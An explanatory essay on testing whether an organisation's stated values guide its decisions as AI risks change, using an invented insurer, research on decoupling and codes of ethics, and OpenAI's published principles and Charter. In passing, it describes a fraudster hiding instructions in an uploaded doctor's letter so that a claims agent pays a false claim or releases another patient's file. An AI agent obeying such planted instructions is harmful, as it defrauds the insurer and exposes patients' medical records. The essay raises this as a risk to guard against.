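# Testing whether an organisation's values still guide its decisions as AI risks change

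## What it means for a stated value to guide a decision

Organisations that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) publish statements about how they intend to behave. A company may post principles on its website, write a mission into its founding documents, or promise to hold back any AI model that fails certain safety tests. A values review is a planned check of whether such statements changed what the organisation decided, and whether they still suit the risks it faces. The practice draws on business ethics and organisation theory, whose scholars have studied how official policy differs from daily conduct since at least the 1970s.

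A stated value is a principle, mission or commitment that an organisation has published or formally adopted to guide its conduct. A mission gives the organisation's reason for existing. Collins and Porras (1996), in *Building Your Company's Vision*, call this the core purpose and quote the drug maker Merck's: "To preserve and improve human life." Some companies back their mission with a legal form such as the public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must by law weigh a stated public benefit alongside its shareholders' interests. Principles are shorter rules of conduct, such as fairness or respect for privacy, and usually apply to everyone on staff. A frontier safety framework, an AI developer's published policy on assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models, is much narrower. An early example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023.

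Here, a decision is a choice that managers or a board make, such as a launch, a contract or an exception to a rule. An AI model's output is not a decision in this sense. When a model refuses a loan, the decision is the choice somebody made to let the model refuse loans.

AI can create new risks for an organisation, which are possible harms that the organisation did not face before. It can also amplify existing risks by making known harms more likely, larger or harder to reverse.

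### Marlow, an invented insurer

Marlow is an invented health insurer with 3,000 staff. Its stated value is that every customer can have a refused claim reviewed by a person. For some years, software has sorted incoming claims, and a human claims handler has decided which to refuse. Marlow is now replacing this arrangement with AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own by operating other software. The agents will refuse claims themselves.

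| Marlow, per year (invented) | AI-assisted triage | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 400,000 | 400,000 |
| Who or what refuses a claim | A claims handler | An agent |
| Refusals | 20,000 | 32,000 |
| Wrongful refusals | 1,000 | 3,200 |
| Customers' requests for review | 2,500 | 4,000 |
| Cost of review by a person, at $100 each | $250,000 | $400,000 |
| Access to company systems | Claims queue only | Medical records and payments |

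Wrongful refusals are an old harm for an insurer, but the agents make them more than three times as common, so this risk is amplified. The last row of the table shows a new risk. The agents need company credentials, meaning the logins to Marlow's medical records and payment system. A fraudster who hides instructions in an uploaded doctor's letter might get an agent to pay a false claim or release another patient's file, neither of which the old sorting software could do.

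These risks affect the stated value differently. More refusals make the promise more expensive to keep, because the yearly cost of human review rises from $250,000 to $400,000. The promise doesn't cover the credentials, because a customer's right to a human reviewer has no bearing on a stolen medical file. Marlow could keep its promise in full and still have no guidance on the new risk.

### The counterfactual test

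Marlow's managers must decide how to handle the 4,000 requests for review. They can pay people $400,000 a year to do it, or have a second AI system review the contested refusals for $5 each, or $20,000 in total. If they keep the people, their choice matches the stated value, but the value may not have guided it.

A value guided a decision if the same managers, facing the same law and prices and having the same information, would have chosen differently without it. If they would have bought the automated check without the value, then the value guided their decision to keep the human reviewers, and they gave up $380,000 a year for it. If they would have kept the reviewers anyway, their choice only happens to match the value.

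Decisions often match a stated value without being guided by it, and this can happen because nothing conflicted with the value. Marlow kept its promise for years under the old triage system without having a reason to break it. It already employed handlers who knew the claims, and nobody had offered it a cheaper way to review a refusal. Its unbroken record is almost no evidence of what it will do when $380,000 is at stake.

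The law may also have required the choice. If Marlow's regulator orders insurers to provide human review, Marlow would keep its reviewers whether or not it had ever stated a value. The value could still show in what Marlow does beyond the legal minimum, such as answering in five days when the rule allows sixty.

Profit could also explain a decision to keep human reviewers. Suppose they would catch 300 wrongful refusals a year that the automated check would miss, and each would cost Marlow $1,500 in legal fees and compensation. The reviewers would save $450,000 and cost only $380,000 more than the software, so a finance director who had never read the stated value would keep them.

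The test can come out negative even when managers still hold the value and would act on it. They might have kept the reviewers on principle even if the regulator had been silent. In that case, the law and the value were each enough to produce the decision, so removing the value alone would change nothing. Marlow can conclude only that this decision doesn't show whether the value works. It needs to test a decision that law and profit had not already settled.

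Collins and Porras proposed an early, related test for managers drafting a list of core values. Managers ask whether the company would keep each proposed value if circumstances changed and holding it began to hurt the business. At one high-technology company, the chief executive asked the team whether they would still list quality if it made no difference in their markets in ten years. They said no, so quality stayed in the strategy but off the list. They emphatically said yes to innovation. In this exercise, managers imagine different circumstances and decide whether they would keep the value. The counterfactual test instead involves changing the value and seeing whether a decision would change. The exercise also relies entirely on managers' predictions about themselves, which they can make without giving anything up.

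### Evidence about a choice nobody made

To test whether a value guided a decision, we have to compare the decision with the one the organisation would have made without that value, which nobody can observe. Every claim about what caused a particular event has this limitation, yet investigators of accidents and crimes still make such claims daily, using the evidence left behind. For a decision, the useful evidence is the reasons people recorded at the time, the options they refused and the drawbacks they accepted.

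Reasons belong in a decision record, a note that managers write as they decide, giving the options, the reasons, the values they considered and who decided. Reasons written down later are less reliable because managers then know how things turned out and can pick the noblest reason that fits. A decision record can also mislead if its author expects an auditor to read it. Refused options and accepted costs are harder to fake. If Marlow's file holds a supplier's quote for the $20,000 system and a budget line for $400,000 of human review, the managers plainly gave something up, though law and profit still have to be ruled out as the reason.

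In Fortune's *Change is Good* (1995), Jim Collins describes how Hewlett-Packard's founders, who held respect for the individual as a core value, turned down large government contracts that would have forced the company to hire and fire workers in cycles. They passed up growth and profit by refusing. A decision like this, in which following the stated value means giving up money, time, power or competitive position, is a conflict case. Collins and Porras quote Ralph Larsen, then chief executive of Johnson & Johnson, as saying of his company's values that "we would hold them even if they became a competitive disadvantage". Larsen may well have meant it, but the refused contracts are better evidence. They are not conclusive, because Collins adds that the refusal benefited the company by making workers more loyal, so perhaps the founders were shrewd about staffing and would have refused even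 without the value. Knowing what they expected when they refused would help to settle this, and only a record from the time could show it.

Some values guide decisions by keeping people from ever considering an option. *The Value of Corporate Culture* (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2013) describes a firm that raises customer service to the level of a value as making "a commitment not to engage in economic calculations". If every manager at Marlow regards automated review as unthinkable, nobody asks for a quote, so the file shows no option that was refused and no cost that was accepted. The value therefore leaves the least evidence when it is strongest. A reviewer can recover part of that evidence by looking at what competitors did in the same position and pricing the option that nobody at Marlow raised.

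AI systems add another kind of trace, since they log their outputs. Lu (2026), in *Is your AI a witness for the defense or prosecution?*, describes a European bank whose new credit model turned down noticeably more applicants from certain poorer and more diverse urban postcodes, even after allowing for income and credit history. For five years the bank had told regulators, investors and employees that fair access to credit was central to its identity. An internal monitoring script exposed the pattern within two weeks of launch. The model produced the refusals, but managers had made the underlying decisions earlier, when they let it learn from past lending that nobody had ever audited for bias. Logs like these are good evidence that the bank's conduct did not match its promise, but much weaker evidence of why, or of what the managers would have done without the promise.

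### Espoused theory, theory-in-use and decoupling

People can give false accounts of their own reasons without lying. Chris Argyris and Donald Schön built a theory around this in 1974. A person's espoused theory is how they say they would act in a situation, and their theory-in-use is the set of mostly tacit assumptions that governs what they do. The overview *Chris Argyris* gives the example of a worker who rushes out of the office, saying that a client has a crisis, when the real reason is boredom with the paperwork. The worker may half believe the explanation. In the preface to their book, which Gall quotes, Argyris and Schön suggest that people struggle to learn new theories of action because older ones already determine their practice.

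Argyris and Schön described the espoused theory and the theory-in-use as two theories, rather than as a split between theory and action. An observer can reconstruct a theory-in-use from behaviour. It includes governing variables, which are the things a person tries to keep within acceptable limits, and most situations force some trade-off between them. Marlow's espoused theory is its stated value. Its theory-in-use might be to keep the average claim under nine days, keep the cost of handling flat, and give a refusal to a human reviewer when one is free. No manager would say that aloud, and possibly no manager has ever thought it in those words. It may also have shifted over the years without anyone deciding that it should, which is value drift. Asking managers whether they follow a value therefore tells a reviewer little, because they answer with the espoused theory. *Chris Argyris* notes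 that Argyris or his associates carried out the vast majority of the research on the models that grew out of this work, so there is little independent support for them.

Organisations have reasons to let their practice differ from their stated policies. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, asked why researchers so often find that formal rules in companies, schools and hospitals have little to do with the work, if organisations adopt those rules to coordinate it. They answered that organisations adopt many formal structures because society expects a proper organisation to have them. Meeting that expectation brings legitimacy, which in turn brings resources and better odds of survival, whether or not the structure improves the work. But the expected structure often clashes with practical demands. Enforcing it strictly would hurt efficiency, and dropping it would forfeit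 the legitimacy, so the organisation keeps the structure without making daily work follow it. Meyer and Rowan called this separation of formal policy from practice "decoupling".

Meyer and Rowan also described how this looks from inside. Goals become vague. Managers delegate work to professionals and do not look closely. Data on results go missing: "Hospitals treat, not cure, patients." Inspections become ceremonial, because a real one might expose the gap, and everyone assumes that everyone else is acting in good faith. They insisted that this confidence "is in no way fraudulent", and thought it might be the most reasonable way to get people's best efforts out of an awkward arrangement. In Marlow's case, the company has a review policy, a policy owner and a page on its website, but nobody counts how many customers who ask for a human reviewer get one.

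Later work supports the point about good faith. In *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) studied 17 multinational corporations through 359 interviews with people inside and outside them. Firms under identical pressures decoupled in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units responded without coordination across the firm, the gap was sometimes intentional and sometimes emerged without anyone intending it. A reviewer who finds a gap at Marlow therefore cannot conclude from it that anyone planned it.

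Bromley and Powell, in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argued that the gap between means and ends has become more common and more important than the gap between policy and practice. An organisation can follow its policy exactly while the policy fails to achieve its purpose. Marlow could provide a human reviewer to every customer who asks for one, and the reviewer could spend ninety seconds confirming whatever the agent had concluded. That arrangement would pass a check of policy against practice. It might also pass the counterfactual test, if Marlow really did pay for the reviewers because of its value.

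Lu reports a result consistent with Meyer and Rowan's prediction that organisations with much to protect would try to minimise inspection. In 12,555 firm-year observations from 1,704 US public companies, disingenuous ethical language was associated with weaker social performance, and the association was weaker where firms faced stronger monitoring. These are correlations, and closely monitored firms may differ from the rest in other ways.

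### Three studies of whether stated values matter

Guiso and colleagues read the websites of every company in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms, between June and October 2011. They recorded each value in the company's own words, then sorted the fifty most common into nine groups according to which words companies used together. The integrity group, for example, included honesty and accountability. About 85% of the companies advertised values. Innovation appeared at 80% of them and integrity at 70%. The researchers then compared the advertised values with Tobin's q (a company's market value relative to the cost of replacing its assets), return on sales, customer satisfaction and the frequency of class-action lawsuits. The only link they found was that customer satisfaction was higher at firms that advertised integrity.

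Guiso and colleagues used staff surveys from 679 companies that had applied for a place on a list of the best employers between 2007 and 2011. They measured perceived integrity by how strongly staff agreed with two statements, including "Management's actions match its words". Firms with higher scores did better, and a rise of one standard deviation in perceived integrity was associated with a rise of 0.19 standard deviations in Tobin's q. Contented employees tend to give high marks on everything (the halo effect), so the economists controlled for answers to an unrelated statement about whether the workplace was physically safe. When they used a different control statement, "I can be myself around here", the figure was 0.47, which suggests that the size of the association is rather uncertain. They also say that the correlations do not prove causation.

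*The value of corporate culture* (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2015) reports in its abstract that "proclaimed values appear irrelevant". That is a fair conclusion about company performance, but it doesn't show that stated values have no effect on decisions. A value that makes Marlow spend an extra $380,000 a year has guided a decision and lowered profit, so a value could guide a company's decisions and still have no link with its financial results, or a negative one. An early draft of the paper, *The Value of Corporate Values* (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2011), is closer to the question of whether values guide decisions. It found no correlation between advertised values and the values that employees, or even managers, held.

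Sull, Turconi and Sull (2020) compared the official values of more than 500 large organisations with 1.2 million employee reviews on the website Glassdoor in *When It Comes to Culture, Does Your Company Walk the Talk?*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review. They measured a company's emphasis on a value by dividing one by the number of values it listed, so innovation counted for 25% at the broker Charles Schwab, which lists four values, and for 5% at the lender Quicken Loans, which lists 19. They ranked each company within its industry. For each of nine common values, they measured reputation as the share of employees mentioning the value who did so positively. They found no correlation between emphasis and reputation for any of the nine. All the coefficients were very weak, and those for collaboration, customer orientation, execution and diversity were negative.

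Employee reviews are closer to conduct than a share price is, but they still measure opinion. The people who write them are not a random sample of staff, and few are present when a board considers a launch. A company might also stress collaboration because its departments do not collaborate, which would lower the correlation even if the value were slowly helping.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Business Judgment and ESG* (2024), by contrast, reports cautiously optimistic findings that managers' commitments to environmental, social and governance principles may help to predict what their companies later do, even though the commitments have no legal force. But a commitment that predicts a company's decisions doesn't necessarily guide them. Managers who already intend to cut emissions have good reason to announce it, and the announcement then predicts the cuts without causing them.

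Random assignment avoids that problem by creating two groups that differ only in whether they have the value in front of them. Comparing the groups shows the effect of the value, which nobody can observe for a single decision. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) reports such an experiment with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Each participant imagined having just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. They told the rest that the backbone was the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, and showed them a short version of it. Everyone then worked through 11 dilemmas, most of them adapted from questions on a programmers'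 forum, and chose between two actions or answered "unsure".

The code made no statistically significant difference to students' or professionals' answers in any of the 11 dilemmas. In one, a developer could copy company data to a personal drive to work at home, or stay late at the office. Among professionals, 84% chose to stay late, whether they had seen the code (41 of 49) or not (47 of 56).

The experiment has limits. It measured what people said they would do at an imaginary company, with no deadline and no manager waiting. Real dilemmas also often allow more than two responses. McNamara and colleagues acknowledge that a larger sample might have revealed an effect, and earlier experiments in other fields had mixed results, with several finding fewer unethical choices when a code was present. The control group had also just heard that their new employer cared about ethics, so the comparison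 measures what a written code adds to a general appeal to ethics, which is less than the full effect of stating a value.

One dilemma in the study, about writing software to cheat a test, resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars ran cleanly only when they detected an inspection. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal afterwards had agreed to write the software, compared with 12 of the other 44. Students were not randomly assigned to know about Volkswagen, and those who follow such news may be more scrupulous to begin with. McNamara and colleagues nonetheless suggest that showing developers how their own choice resembles a notorious case may influence them where a code of ethics does not.

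## Writing values so that a decision can fail them

Almost any claims system would satisfy the value published by Marlow, the invented insurer. Every customer could still "have a refused claim reviewed by a person" if the person saw only the AI agent's summary, or if Marlow put the request form on the ninth page of the refusal letter. A value becomes testable once somebody can describe, in advance, a decision that would break it. To make a value testable, its writers have to decide which decisions it covers, who applies it, what counts as a breach, what evidence the organisation keeps, who may grant exceptions, and which value takes priority when values conflict.

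### Marlow's value, rewritten

| Marlow (invented) | Weak wording | Testable wording | A case that each decides differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | "Refused claims" | Any choice by managers or the board that changes how Marlow refuses, part-pays or closes claims, or handles requests for review | A manager lets agents close doubtful claims as "incomplete". Weak: allowed, since nobody refused anything. Testable: covered. |
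| Who applies it | "All of us" | The head of claims, in writing, before anyone approves the choice | The IT department orders the $5 automated review. Weak: nobody in IT thinks to ask. Testable: the order waits for the head of claims. |
| Breach | "Reviewed by a person" | Approving or continuing an arrangement that denies a customer who asks a reviewer who reads the whole file, can overturn the refusal, and answers within ten working days | Reviewers get ninety seconds and the agent's summary. Weak: value kept. Testable: value broken. |
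| Evidence | None | A decision record for each choice, and a log of each review with files opened, time spent and outcome | Managers report 4,000 reviews, but the logs hold 3,400. Weak: the report stands. Testable: 600 reviews count as not done. |
| Exceptions | "Where practicable" | Only the board's risk committee, in writing, for up to 30 days | Requests treble, and the head of claims suspends reviews until the new year. Weak: allowed. Testable: a breach. |
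| Priority | "We balance our values" | Human review comes before cost and speed, but after the security of medical records | Temporary reviewers could clear a backlog if they had unrestricted access to every patient's file. Weak: managers choose. Testable: they must find a safer way, even if some answers come late. |

The breach is the hardest part to word. Under the testable wording, a head of claims breaks the value by setting a quota that nobody can meet without skimming files, though a reviewer who skims one file does not. The breach can therefore occur before any customer complains, sometimes in the budget. Suppose a reviewer costs $100 an hour and a proper review takes an hour. A budget of $100,000 for 4,000 requests allows fifteen minutes for each, so whoever signs it has broken the value.

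Organisations need an official process for exceptions to their values because managers under pressure will make exceptions anyway, and without a process they will do so quietly. Written exceptions are also useful later because they record where a value conflicted with something the managers considered more important.

Ranking values is uncomfortable, but it gives a firmer test than a promise to balance them. California's attorney general secured such a ranking from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, when the company restructured in October 2025. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the board of OpenAI's new public benefit corporation must consider only the mission on safety and security issues, and may not consider stockholders' financial interests. Directors would fail this test if the minutes showed that they had released a risky model to meet a revenue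 target. But Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, points out that OpenAI has not publicly described which decisions it counts as "safety and security", so the test's coverage is unclear.

### Rules, standards and goals

A rule, such as "no agent may refuse a claim above $10,000", fixes the answer in advance. A standard, such as "an agent may have only the access its task reasonably requires", leaves the answer to someone's judgment at the time. A published goal names a result to work towards, such as halving wrongful refusals within two years.

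The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) that rules and standards differ in when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide the content of a rule before people act, while a court decides the content of a standard afterwards. Rules therefore take more work to write and less to apply, so they are worth writing when the same choice comes up often. Marlow's agents refuse 32,000 claims a year, which justifies writing a rule about refusals. The board may decide only once a year whether to give the agents new powers, so a standard suits that decision better.

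Rules are easy to check, but people can only write them for risks they have thought of. Suppose Marlow's security policy has a rule, written when only people logged in, that no employee may share a login. An agent with its own login complies with the rule, but a fraudster can still steer it with instructions hidden in a doctor's letter. Anyone applying the standard about reasonable access would at least have to ask why an agent that sorts claims can also release payments.

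But whoever applies a standard can usually find a reading that permits the launch they want. Marlow can limit this by having someone who gains nothing from the launch make the judgment, and by keeping a record of past rulings so that the next manager has to explain any departure from them. Rules and standards also work well together. OpenAI's risk thresholds act as rules, but under the agreement with California, its Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even where the thresholds would permit it, so the committee can use its judgment on whatever they miss.

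Goals are the loosest of the three. If Marlow aims to cut wrongful refusals from 3,200 to 1,600, no single launch or contract breaks that aim, and after a bad year Marlow need only try harder. Goals make sense where nobody yet knows what is achievable, and a company may prefer them for that reason, as Anthropic did when it moved from a commitment to pause towards published goals. Marlow could make its goal testable by tying a decision to it, such as giving the agents no new kinds of claim if wrongful refusals are still above 2,400 after a year.

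Changing one verb can make a rule much weaker. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its frontier safety framework, includes work with third parties to evaluate models and stress-test safeguards. Not For Private Gain observe that OpenAI writes only that it "may solicit and obtain input" in its later Frontier Governance Framework. No decision could breach that wording. OpenAI wrote the later document to comply with Californian and European rules, and breaking it exposes the company to penalties under California law. This comparison comes from OpenAI's critics, but the incentive they describe applies to any company, because its lawyers have more reason to write "may" when the penalties for a breach are higher.

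### Meeting the measure and defeating the purpose

Once Marlow has a testable wording, somebody will want a number for it. An obvious choice is the share of requests that a person reviews within ten working days, with a target of 95%. Managers could hit that target by limiting each review to ninety seconds. At that pace, 4,000 reviews would take 100 hours a year and cost $10,000, half the price of the automated system and a fortieth of the cost of proper review. Managers could also make the request form harder to find, because 95% would be easy to reach if only 1,000 customers managed to ask.

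Economists call this problem Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who described it in 1975 while writing about monetary policy. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave it its familiar form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood's *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006) collects examples from the English health service. Hospitals had to see emergency patients within four hours of arrival, and some kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were sure they could meet the limit.

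It helps to have a second measure that gets worse when people game the first. In both versions of Marlow's system, customers ask for a review of 12.5% of refusals, so a sudden fall to 3% would suggest that somebody had made the review form harder to find. Review outcomes help too. One refusal in ten is wrongful, so if customers asked at random, careful reviewers would overturn about 400 of the 4,000 refusals they review. Customers with a good case probably ask more often, which would push the number up. If reviewers overturn only 40, they are probably confirming whatever the agents concluded.

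Making 400 overturned refusals the new target would be a mistake, because reviewers could meet it by overturning the wrong ones. The figure works better as a trigger for checking the files. Marlow could have an outside clinician reread a random 200 refusals that reviewers upheld. It could also add 50 refusals it knows to be wrongful to the queue, without warning, and count how many the reviewers catch. Keeping managers' bonuses separate from the measure removes much of the motive to game it. These safeguards are not foolproof and they cost money, so it makes sense to save the expensive checks for the values whose failure would hurt people most.

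### IEEE 7000

In 2021, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that writes technical standards, issued IEEE 7000, a procedure engineers can use to turn values into requirements. The people using the standard choose the values.

A team first describes how the planned system will work, where people will use it and whom it will affect. It then asks those people, or their representatives, which values are at stake. The questions, drawn from several ethical traditions, cover what good and harm the system might do, how it might affect people's character, and what duties its makers owe. The team ranks the values and gets senior managers to commit to the ranking. Next it writes "ethical value requirements", which state what each value demands of the system, and turns these into verifiable technical or organisational requirements. It assesses the risk that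 the system will fail each one and designs controls to match. Throughout, it keeps a register that links every requirement to the value behind it.

At Marlow, patients and claims handlers might name recourse, meaning a real chance to get a wrong refusal corrected. The ethical requirement could be that a customer can always reach someone with the power to overturn an agent's decision. One technical requirement would be that no agent can close a claim while a request for review is open, which a tester can check in an afternoon. If a manager later deletes that requirement to save time, the register shows which value the manager gave up. The procedure is useful to a values review mainly because it turns a small technical change into a visible decision. But it covers only system design, so it would not help Marlow's board decide whether to take on a contract or cut the reviewers' budget.

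There is little evidence on the standard's use, and most of it comes from case studies of products such as a telemedicine service. Some of the best known come from Sarah Spiekermann of the Vienna University of Economics and Business, who helped lead work on the standard. The case studies suggest that teams can follow the method and that it helps them find concerns ordinary product planning misses. They don't show that companies using it make different decisions when upholding a value becomes expensive.

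### Mittelstadt's argument, and what has changed

When Brent Mittelstadt published *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* in 2019, at least 84 initiatives had issued ethical principles for AI. Many of the lists resembled the four classic principles of medical ethics: respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice. Mittelstadt, a philosopher at Oxford, argued that the resemblance was misleading because principles work in medicine under conditions that AI development lacked. Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and have a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to put the patient's interests first. They can draw on a long professional history to understand what good conduct looks like, and they have tried methods, such as ethics committees, for applying principles to cases. They can also lose their licence. AI developers had no equivalent, so agreement on words like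 "fairness" could hide deep disagreement about what anyone should do.

In her reply, *In Defence of Principlism in AI Ethics and Governance* (2022), Elizabeth Seger accepted that principles make a poor starting point for detailed rules, but thought they could still do good by shaping the culture in which developers work. If she is right, a value might matter without ever deciding a particular case. Evidence of that influence would have to come from the concerns staff raise and the work they refuse to do, because the value's wording alone cannot show it.

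Some of the gaps Mittelstadt identified have narrowed since 2019. IEEE 7000 offers a method for putting principles into practice, but it is not yet proven. California can now penalise a developer that breaks its own safety framework, and OpenAI's agreement with the state's attorney general records that directors of its nonprofit owe fiduciary duties to the nonprofit's mission and to the public. But these legal constraints are limited to particular laws and companies, and an engineer who ignores a principle still has no professional licence that could be revoked.

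Even companies that try to put their principles into practice find it difficult. Jafari Meimandi, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations*, studied a multinational with more than 50 business units. A head-office charter, with principles such as explainability, fairness and privacy, formally applied to every unit. The researchers, from Stanford University and the luxury group LVMH, interviewed staff and read internal documents. Some units included fairness measures in their model checks, while others looked only at performance. Teams had tools for testing fairness but often could not connect them to the charter, and the question "Which RAI metrics matter for this use case?" (RAI stands for responsible AI) often went unanswered. There was often no single route for escalating a high-risk project. The researchers did not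 inspect the AI systems, so their findings cover how units interpreted the charter but not how the resulting models behaved.

People in the field ask for something similar. *Strategic Motivators for Ethical AI System Development* (Akbar, Khan and colleagues, 2025) combined a literature review with a survey to rank what drives ethical development. Governance bodies with clear accountability and named leaders for ethical oversight were among the most critical items. The ranking reflects opinions about what works, which the study did not test on real decisions.

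### Responsible-AI language at four chatbot developers

Michael Moreno and Susan Ariel Aaronson of George Washington University examined ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok and the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot, looking for evidence of responsible AI in what the developers publish. They read the companies' websites, analysed technical documents and questioned the chatbots, according to the university's *Researchers Find Major Gaps Between AI Company Rhetoric and Responsible AI Reality* (2025).

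Only Google and OpenAI mentioned responsible AI or similar language on their websites. None of the four explained there how it shaped the design, development or deployment of their chatbots, or said who was accountable for harm the chatbots caused. In the technical documents of Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek, responsible-AI concepts made up four words in every 100,000. The chatbots gave vague or evasive answers about fairness, inclusivity and democratic values, which the researchers took as a sign that these principles were not part of the chatbots' training. They concluded that governments that want responsible behaviour will have to require or reward it.

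The missing names are the most useful finding for a values review, because a value that no particular person applies is very hard to breach. A follow-up, *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2026), lists the spread of accountability across executives and system designers among the reasons developers struggle with responsible AI. The word count is weaker evidence, because a company could test its models for bias at length without using the phrase "responsible AI", or use it on every page and test nothing. Chatbots are also unreliable sources on their own training, so their evasive answers reveal little about what their developers decided.

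### What OpenAI's five principles would forbid

OpenAI has since published a fuller statement, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which sets out five principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Sam Altman is OpenAI's chief executive, and the company has repeated the five in its public policy agenda as the core principles that guide its work. They are subordinate to its mission, which OpenAI has reworded six times in nine years, according to *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026).

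On democratization, Altman writes that AI labs should not make key decisions about AI alone, and that these decisions should be made through democratic processes. Read strictly, this would forbid OpenAI from making such a decision by itself. But OpenAI could say that a decision was not a key one, and Altman names nobody who could contradict the company.

Empowerment is easier to test. Altman wants users to have broad freedom, but promises to err on the side of caution under uncertainty and to relax constraints "with more evidence". That promise would forbid loosening a safeguard just because a competitor had done so. A reviewer could ask for the evidence and check that it predates the decision, though Altman does not specify how much evidence is enough.

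It is hard to think of an investment that the principle of universal prosperity would rule out. Altman uses it to explain why OpenAI buys huge amounts of computing power while its revenue is relatively small. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* observes in its headline that the principles also serve to justify business decisions. A principle can truthfully explain a decision, but it is useless as a test if it would have explained the opposite decision equally well.

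On resilience, Altman expects periods in which OpenAI will need to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". This is worded as a forecast, though it resembles a commitment to pause. If OpenAI trained a new model during such a period, the forecast would be wrong, but OpenAI would not have broken a commitment. If Altman had written that OpenAI will not proceed until named people agree that the problem is solved, proceeding without their agreement would break that commitment.

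Of OpenAI's five principles, adaptability offers the clearest test, because it includes a promise to be open about when, how and why the principles change. OpenAI would break that promise if it edited the page without saying so, and anyone who had saved the page before and after the edit could prove it. But adaptability also makes the other four principles less binding. Altman can imagine trading some empowerment for more resilience, and he sets no order of priority in advance, so OpenAI could say that a decision against any one of them was a permitted trade.

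So few decisions could fail OpenAI's five principles that a reviewer can learn little from them about whether the company's values guide its decisions. OpenAI puts stricter terms in its Preparedness Framework, and a company can reasonably keep its outlook and its firm commitments in separate documents.

### The promise to stop competing and assist

OpenAI's Charter, first published in April 2018 (Willison, 2026), contains a much sharper promise about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for safety. So if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI commits to stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger might be "a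 better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI's later post *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited this clause as part of how the company's structure aligned its incentives with a good outcome.

Unlike most of the five principles, this one would forbid a recognisable and very expensive decision. If a rival with a good safety record put its chance of building AGI within two years at 60%, and OpenAI was about to launch a competing model, the Charter would appear to rule out the launch. But OpenAI's managers could answer that the rival is not value-aligned, that 60% is too optimistic, that OpenAI is closer to AGI itself, or that the two-year condition is only "typical". The Charter names nobody to settle these points and sets no deadline.

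OpenAI could close most of these loopholes without knowing what AGI will look like. It could appoint an outside panel to estimate each leading developer's chances every six months, publish the criteria for a safety-conscious project, and list what it would stop, such as new training runs above a certain size. If the panel put a qualifying rival's chances above 50% twice in a row, the board would have 90 days to offer help or publish its reasons for refusing. Someone should have the job of watching for the trigger, even though competition law could complicate an agreement between rivals and the vagueness was easier to defend in 2018, when OpenAI said it would work out the specifics case by case.

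People also disagree about whether the promise still stands. In *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, Desmarais (2026) finds that the 2026 principles, unlike the Charter, don't mention stepping aside, and concludes that OpenAI will no longer do it. But OpenAI has not withdrawn the Charter. Its agreement with California requires the new corporation to publish the Charter, and Delaware's attorney general made the restructuring conditional on the corporation using the Charter's principles to carry out its mission (Delaware News, 2025). Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) treats this as a renewed commitment, but argues that it would legally bind the corporation only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, which it is not. In September 2026 the campaign asked OpenAI to confirm the promise and describe how it had prepared to keep it.

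On November 30, 2026, OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that, from a commercial perspective, competition drives progress and "helps prevent a concentration of power". This does not contradict the Charter, since a company can favour competition in general and still stop competing in the late stages of AGI development. But it gives OpenAI's managers a principled reason to keep competing, and under the Charter's present wording they would also decide whether it was time to stop.

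## Fixed review dates and events that force a review

Even a well-worded value has no effect until somebody checks a decision against it. An organisation can schedule that check for a fixed date, such as the first Monday in March, or tie it to a trigger, an event named in advance that forces an early review.

A fixed date is dependable because it prompts a review even if nobody has noticed or admitted a problem. But AI systems can change a great deal between annual reviews. If Marlow, the invented insurer, holds its review in March and gives its AI agents access to the payment system in April, eleven months pass before anyone has to ask whether the access suits its values. Managers who know the date can also schedule an awkward launch for the week after it.

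Triggers are faster than fixed dates, but they work only if someone notices the event, recognises it as one on the list, and speaks up, often just before a launch that their own manager wants. An organisation that relies on triggers alone can go years without a review and wrongly assume that none was needed.

### How long a change waits at Marlow

Suppose Marlow makes six material changes a year, evenly spread. A material change alters what the agents can do, whom they deal with, or how closely people check them. With annual reviews, a change waits between one day and almost twelve months for review, with an average of six months. The average number of unreviewed changes is the number made per year multiplied by the average wait in years, which is 6 × 0.5 = 3. Quarterly reviews cut the average wait to about six weeks and the number unreviewed to 6 × 0.125 = 0.75.

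Marlow's switch to agents added 2,200 wrongful refusals a year, or about 42 a week. If a review would have stopped them, customers would face 1,100 during the average wait under annual reviews and 275 under quarterly ones.

If each full review takes $30,000 of staff time, going from annual to quarterly reviews costs an extra $90,000 a year. It shortens the wait for six changes by four and a half months each, or 27 months in total, so each month of waiting avoided costs about $3,300. Going from quarterly to monthly costs another $240,000 a year and shortens each wait by only one more month, so each month avoided costs $40,000. People who review the same system every month will probably also stop reading closely.

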